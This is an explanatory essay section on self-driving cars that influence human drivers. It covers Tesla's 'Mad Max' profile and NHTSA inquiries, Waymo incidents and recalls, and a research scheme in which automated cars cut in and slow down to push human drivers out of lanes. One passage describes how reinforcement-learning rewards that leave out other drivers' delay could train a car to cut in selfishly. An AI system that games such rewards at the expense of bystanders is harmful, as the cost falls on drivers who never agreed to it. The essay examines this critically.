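In late 2025 Waymo reported that its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers. It now estimates that its cars had prevented injuries to at least 841 people over 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. Probably more than half of those miles came after the cars became more assertive, so the change has not obviously made them dangerous. But crash figures leave out drivers who braked in time, and a selfish merge is most likely to harm other drivers by delaying them or making them brake.

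### A setting for owners in a hurry

Tesla lets owners choose how aggressively their cars drive under Full Self-Driving (Supervised), software that steers, accelerates and brakes while a person watches the road. In October 2025, version 14.1.2 added a profile called Mad Max, with "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the existing Hurry profile, according to the release note in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*. Insurance Business' *Tesla's 'Mad Max' mode draws scrutiny* reports that Tesla tried out a profile with the same name in 2018.

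This resembles Schwarting and colleagues' suggestion that users might choose how much weight their car gives to others. But the release note covers only speed and lane changes, so the profile may not change any such weight.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, soon asked Tesla for more information. It added that the person behind the wheel "is fully responsible for driving the vehicle" (Engadget, *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*). Tesla did not respond publicly at the time. Its general position is that the software needs active supervision and does not make the car self-driving (Shepardson, 2025, *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode*).

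Making the owner responsible gives them a reason to avoid crashes and traffic tickets, but much less reason to care about a driver who has to brake when the car cuts in.

NHTSA was already investigating the software in nearly three million Teslas, after incidents that led to at least 14 crashes and 23 injuries. The agency's letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), reports 62 complaints and defines the alleged defect as the software's response to traffic signals, signs and lane markings, including its warnings to the driver. Examples include running red lights, entering the opposing lane and going straight on from a turn-only lane. A lawful merge that forces another driver to brake hard would not fit that definition.

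The agency's other inquiries also concern problems other than self-serving driving. One, which NHTSA upgraded in March 2026, is about how the software handles reduced visibility. Another began with a petition claiming that Tesla's own robotaxis, a fleet of about 1,000, speed in active school zones. The agency was still reviewing that petition in October 2026, according to *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026). A regulator can check a car's speed against a posted limit, but there is no comparable limit on how hard a car may make the driver behind it brake.

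### Why assertive driving reveals so little about the planner

In the merging example, the selfish nested planner cuts in by a = 2. The older kind of planner, which predicts no braking, would do the same if its designer gave progress four times the weight, because it would then maximise 4a − a². A faster driving profile could work this way, by raising the weight on speed without predicting anyone's reaction.

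A car can become more assertive because its objective gives more weight to other drivers' interests. Suppose a company replaces the older planner, which chose a = 1/2, with a nested planner that maximises R_R + R_H and chooses a = 2/3. The driver behind would see a pushier car, even though its objective now fully includes that driver's losses, which the old planner left out.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes parts of the company's driving software. One component predicts what other road users will do and generates possible paths for the car. A separate layer checks each path before the car follows it. Waymo trains the software partly by reinforcement learning, in which the software practises in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties for what it does.

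The company wants the result to be "safe, comfortable, and compliant", but it does not list what earns a reward or say whether the predictions change with the path the car is considering, as they do in the 2016 method. Even if they do not, the software could learn to rely on other drivers without any nested search. If simulated drivers braked whenever the car cut in, and the reward left out their delay, training would favour cutting in.

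Driving that looks selfish can also have a different cause. In autumn 2026, a widely shared video showed a Waymo trying to get past California Highway Patrol officers during a traffic break, in which patrol cars weave across the lanes to slow everyone behind them. A human driver who did that would seem very inconsiderate. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, attributes it to software that cannot always interpret unfamiliar situations. This seems more likely than a planner that correctly identified the traffic break but gave it little weight.

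From 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing that incident and another in which three of its cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the company said nobody was hurt and there was no collision near the construction site. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A recall on 20 November covers closed freeway lanes and junctions where someone directs traffic by hand, and the company is carrying it out as a software update. These actions do not establish that the cars were too assertive with other drivers.

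### Rearranging traffic to fit more cars

Companies that operate fleets could use their cars' influence on human drivers for goals other than each car's own progress. In *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*, Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues (2018) used the nested optimisation of Sadigh et al. (2016) to sort traffic so that more cars fit on the road.

Automated cars can follow one another closely, which traffic engineers call *platooning*. Lazar and colleagues assume that an automated car leaves a short gap behind another automated car and a long one behind a human driver, while human drivers always leave a long gap. Take cars 4 metres long, with gaps of 11 and 30 metres, and let f be the share of cars that are automated. The average length of road per car is then

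- 34 − 19f² metres if the cars are in random order, because a car and the one ahead are both automated with probability f²
- 34 − 19f metres if all the automated cars are together

With half the cars automated, sorting reduces the average space per car from 29.25 to 24.5 metres, so about 19% more cars fit. Lazar and colleagues prove that the gain with these lengths can never exceed about 20%, and that no choice of lengths could more than double capacity. A 20% gain could still matter in heavy traffic, because it would cut congestion delay by about half under a standard formula in which that delay rises with the fourth power of traffic relative to capacity.

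The sorting has three phases. First, the automated cars move into their assigned lanes, merging into small gaps by relying on human drivers to slow down. Next, if there are enough automated cars to fill a lane, they clear the human drivers out of it. An automated car pulls in front of a human driver and slows down until the driver moves to the lane on the right. Finally, the automated cars in the remaining mixed lane close up into platoons.

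Given the lengths above, about 69% of cars on a two-lane road would need to be automated before one lane could be reserved for them. Below that share, all the deliberate displacement happens in the mixed lane, where an automated car gets the human driver behind it to change lanes and then joins the next automated car. On a two-lane road, this last phase adds at most about 9% to the capacity achievable by sorting cars by lane alone.

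Each automated car plans for its influence on only one human driver and treats everyone else's actions as fixed, including those of the other automated cars. Lazar and colleagues made this simplification because the nested search takes so much computation. Even so, their simulations of 20 cars on two lanes ran on a computing cluster and used up to 36 gigabytes of memory.

In nearly all of these runs, capacity was between the level expected without any influence and the theoretical maximum. A few runs exceeded the maximum, which is only approximate for so few cars. Capacity fell further short of the maximum when many cars were automated than when few were. Lazar and colleagues attribute this to the cars planning one at a time, each accounting for only one other car.

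The human drivers were all simulated. They maximised rewards from the 2016 work, so they responded much as the planner expected. Siebinga and colleagues' results on German motorways give reason to doubt that real drivers would do the same. If a driver stayed in the lane when the car in front slowed down, both cars would hold up traffic in the lane that the manoeuvre was meant to free.

### Who bears the cost of better flow?

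When an automated car makes a driver leave a lane, that driver may lose time twice, once when the car pulls in front and again when it slows down. This is requested harm, because the designer rewards the car for making the driver move. The measure of success is how many cars fit on the road at normal speed, so it leaves out the delay and risk of getting them into position. The displaced driver may gain later if congestion eases, but so does everyone else, including people who never had to move.

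Adding the driver's losses to the objective would help, though not necessarily by much. Suppose that in the merging example, two more cars gain as much as the robot car from each unit of cut-in. A planner that adds up everyone's rewards, including the human driver's, maximises

3a − 3a²/4

and chooses a = 2. That is exactly what the selfish planner chose, and the human driver again gets −2. The total is now positive, at 3, because the robot car gains 1 and the other two cars gain 2 each. But the driver who brakes is no better off for having lost out to a good cause.

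This is a familiar objection to adding up gains and losses across people, and traffic planners have some answers. A road closure also delays some drivers for the sake of others, but a public authority usually decides on it and drivers can challenge the decision. The same person might also be displaced on some days and benefit on others, which would be fairer. But in Lazar and colleagues' scheme, the burden always falls on people driving their own cars, while the passengers of automated cars may get a lane to themselves.

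Sadigh describes an alternative called *altruistic autonomy*, in which some automated cars take a longer route to relieve a congested one. Their passengers bear the delay, and a ride-hailing company can offer them a lower price for accepting it. In simulations, average travel time in the best arrangement with altruistic cars was a quarter of that in the worst arrangement where everyone chose selfishly. This comparison overstates the benefit, because selfish drivers will not always end up in the worst arrangement, but it suggests that a fleet could improve traffic flow without making other drivers move out of its way.
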